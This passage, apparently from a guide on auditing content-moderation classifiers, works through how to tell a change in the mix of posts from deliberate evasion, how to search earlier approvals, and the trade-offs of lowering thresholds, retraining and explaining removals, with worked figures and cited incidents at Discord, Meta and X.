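A 44 percent miss rate could mean that all 2,500 sexual posts became harder to detect. It could also mean that the classifier still missed 30 percent of the original 2,000 posts and missed all 500 new ones. Either way, there are 1,100 misses. If the auditor put the 500 new posts in their own category, the miss rates in the old categories would not have changed, and the whole 4.3 points would count as a mix effect.

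*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) avoids part of this problem by comparing error rates only on kinds of items that are common in both periods. It reports separately how much of a drop in performance comes from items that were rare or absent in the earlier period, since these have no reliable earlier error rate.

Even a correct decomposition may not identify the cause. In one of the researchers' tests, a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs was 70 percent accurate there but 61 percent accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between people's characteristics and employment. But the researchers had deliberately left education out of the data, and Maryland's population is better educated than West Virginia's. The decomposition showed that something was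 missing, but an analyst would have had to work out that it was education. Adding education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70 percent.

More elaborate methods can also confuse the two effects. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) explains that a model's errors on content unlike its training data can look like a changed relationship even if only the mix has changed. Only two of the measures it compared cleanly separated these effects. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) found in a simulation that its attributions depended on whether the analyst's causal assumptions were correct.

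### What would point to manipulation

The recent sample contains about 106 missed sexual posts and the earlier one about 58, few enough for the auditor to read them all. Suppose 45 of the recent posts share an unusual spelling that appears only once in the earlier sample, and their scores rise sharply when the software restores the normal spelling. This explains how the posts got through, but people may have used that spelling for reasons other than evading the classifier. If it is equally common in permitted posts, or on services that don't filter sexual content, it may be slang.

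The order of submissions is better evidence. If the same accounts posted plain versions first and disguised ones after the classifier removed those, the posters were probably reacting to the removals. The case is stronger if the accounts also share payment cards and direct readers to the same seller. Some people may have copied a disguised post without knowing why it looked that way, so evidence against a group doesn't prove what each member intended.

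A rise can also have several causes at once. Meta cut its moderation staff while it was introducing new models, so a rise in errors during that period could come from either change or both. Losing teams also makes an investigation harder. Harrison Dupré reports that one employee tried to discuss a problem with certain teams and found that they no longer existed.

### Searching past approvals

Once the auditor knows the pattern, the platform can look for it among posts it has already approved. It can use fingerprints to find near-copies and compare meanings to find reworded versions. The platform should save the posts, scores and account records before removing anything, or it will destroy evidence it needs for appeals and further analysis.

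Such a search can find many missed violations, but most matches may be harmless. Majumdar and colleagues found 346 violations among the 1,000 unmoderated Bluesky posts that most resembled moderated ones. Automatically removing every match would have wrongly removed the other 654.

A language model could screen the matches before people read them. Gemini 3.5 found 87 percent of the unsafe posts in that group, and 80 percent of its flags were correct. Reviewers would have read about 376 posts instead of 1,000, but would not have seen about 45 of the unsafe ones. The screening model could miss more in a search for disguised posts, because the disguise may fool it too.

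In 2026, the chat service Discord's similarity-matching system wrongly matched harmless pictures of grids, including chessboards and video-game inventories, to known harmful material. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a person always reviews matches before it acts. But a bug kept accounts banned after reviewers had cleared them, affecting about 8,200 users from May to early July. Dellinger's *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (2026) reports that one user said Discord had permanently suspended their account for supposed child sexual abuse material over a screenshot from Minecraft. Platforms should therefore check that a reviewer's decision to clear a user restores the account.

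The posts found in the search are not a random sample, so the auditor can't add them to the estimate of the miss rate. They are still useful as training examples and as a record of when the pattern began.

### Lowering the threshold

A lower removal threshold takes effect immediately, but it also removes more permitted posts. Suppose 2,000 approved posts a day score just below the threshold for sexual content, and 300 of them are prohibited. Lowering the threshold enough to remove all 2,000 would cut misses from 1,500 to 1,200 a day and the miss rate from 14.3 to 11.4 percent. It would also raise wrongful removals from 1,980 to 3,680 a day and reduce precision from 82 to 72 percent.

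If a share p of the additional removals would be correct, the change is worthwhile when

p × (harm of a miss) > (1 − p) × (harm of a wrongful removal).

Here p is 0.15, so removing the posts is justified only if a miss is at least 5.7 times as harmful as a wrongful removal. The platform might judge that to be true of sexual images of children but not of ordinary nudity. It could instead send the 2,000 posts to reviewers, which would take about 33 hours of reviewer time a day at one minute per post.

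Neither measure will help much if the disguise lowers scores far below the threshold. The platform can instead hold just the posts that match the known pattern, and set a date to review the rule so it doesn't keep catching harmless posts after the campaign ends.

### Retraining the classifier

Retraining can help the classifier recognize the new disguise, but training it only on prohibited posts may make it flag anything that looks similar. Xin and colleagues chose 800 recent examples for their update. Sixty percent were toxic posts the model was likely to miss, 25 percent were harmless posts it was likely to flag, and the rest were posts it classified with low confidence. The researchers kept half of the available posts out of training to set the new threshold.

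On the news comments, recall rose from 84.5 to 87.8 percent. The published figures imply that the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged stayed at about 21 percent, so this was a real improvement. On DynaHate, a collection of posts that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers, recall rose much more, from 71 to 85 percent, but the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged also rose, from about 63 to 71 percent. A platform that looked only at recall would have judged the second update more successful.

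Some of the gain may also have come from the threshold. The researchers set the updated model's threshold on new posts, aiming for 85 percent recall, while the old model kept a threshold chosen on old posts. They didn't test the old model with a new threshold, a remedy that would have taken less work than updating the model.

An update with randomly chosen examples had lower recall on both datasets than one with carefully chosen examples, but the paper also reports that the random update missed fewer violations as a share of all posts. Both results can't be true for the same test posts, so it's unclear whether choosing the examples carefully helps.

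The platform should hold back some confirmed evasions from training to test the retrained classifier. These should be whole groups of near-copies, because a classifier that has trained on one version of an advertisement will easily recognise another. The test should also include harmless posts with similar wording. Even a classifier that passes may not detect the next disguise, as happened with the retrained small models in *EvoHarmBench*.

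### Repeating the audit

The follow-up audit needs a new random sample. Even a complete fix may not bring the overall miss rate back to 10 percent. If the classifier again misses 30 percent of sexual content but there are still 2,500 such posts a day, the platform will miss 1,150 violations a day, or 11.0 percent, with the extra percentage point due to the mix effect.

A fall from 1,500 to 1,150 is also hard to confirm. With another 95,000 labels, the interval around the difference is ±325, and the auditor has only a 56 percent chance of finding a statistically significant fall. Running the old and new classifiers on the same recent posts gives a more precise comparison. It also avoids the common mistake of crediting the fix for a fall that happened by chance. Auditors tend to investigate after an unusually bad result, so the next result will often look better even if the fix did nothing.

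One good result may not last. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* reports a July 2026 post by Nikita Bier, X's head of product, saying that one spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. That is a new method every four or five days on average, so the method could change during a weekly audit. A platform facing such a spammer needs to search for new variants every day and use the slower audits to check whether total misses are falling.

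### What to tell posters

Explaining why a post was restricted can help an honest user appeal, but it can also help someone else evade the classifier. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act limits how much platforms can withhold by requiring them to give specific reasons when they restrict a user's post. The requirement doesn't apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, which includes much spam but not every disguised violation.

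A platform can name the rule, identify the post and explain how to appeal without revealing how it detected the manipulation. It can also remove a campaign's posts all at once. The manipulator learns less this way than if the platform removes each version as it appears, but readers see the posts for longer. Platforms also need to protect their internal reasons for removals. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) describes how Reddit once accidentally showed its volunteer moderators the internal details behind its spam removals.

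Secrecy harms people whose posts the platform removes by mistake. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users can often appeal a wrongful ban only to more AI. If the appeal system has the same fault as the classifier, and the user doesn't know what evidence to challenge, the platform may never discover the mistake. A person with access to the full evidence should therefore decide appeals from the incident.

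The platform can tell the public more than it tells an individual poster. It can publish how many posts it removed in the search, how many it restored and how the threshold change affected wrongful removals, without describing the disguise. If it doesn't publish this information, someone may leak it. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen revealed errors in Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content.
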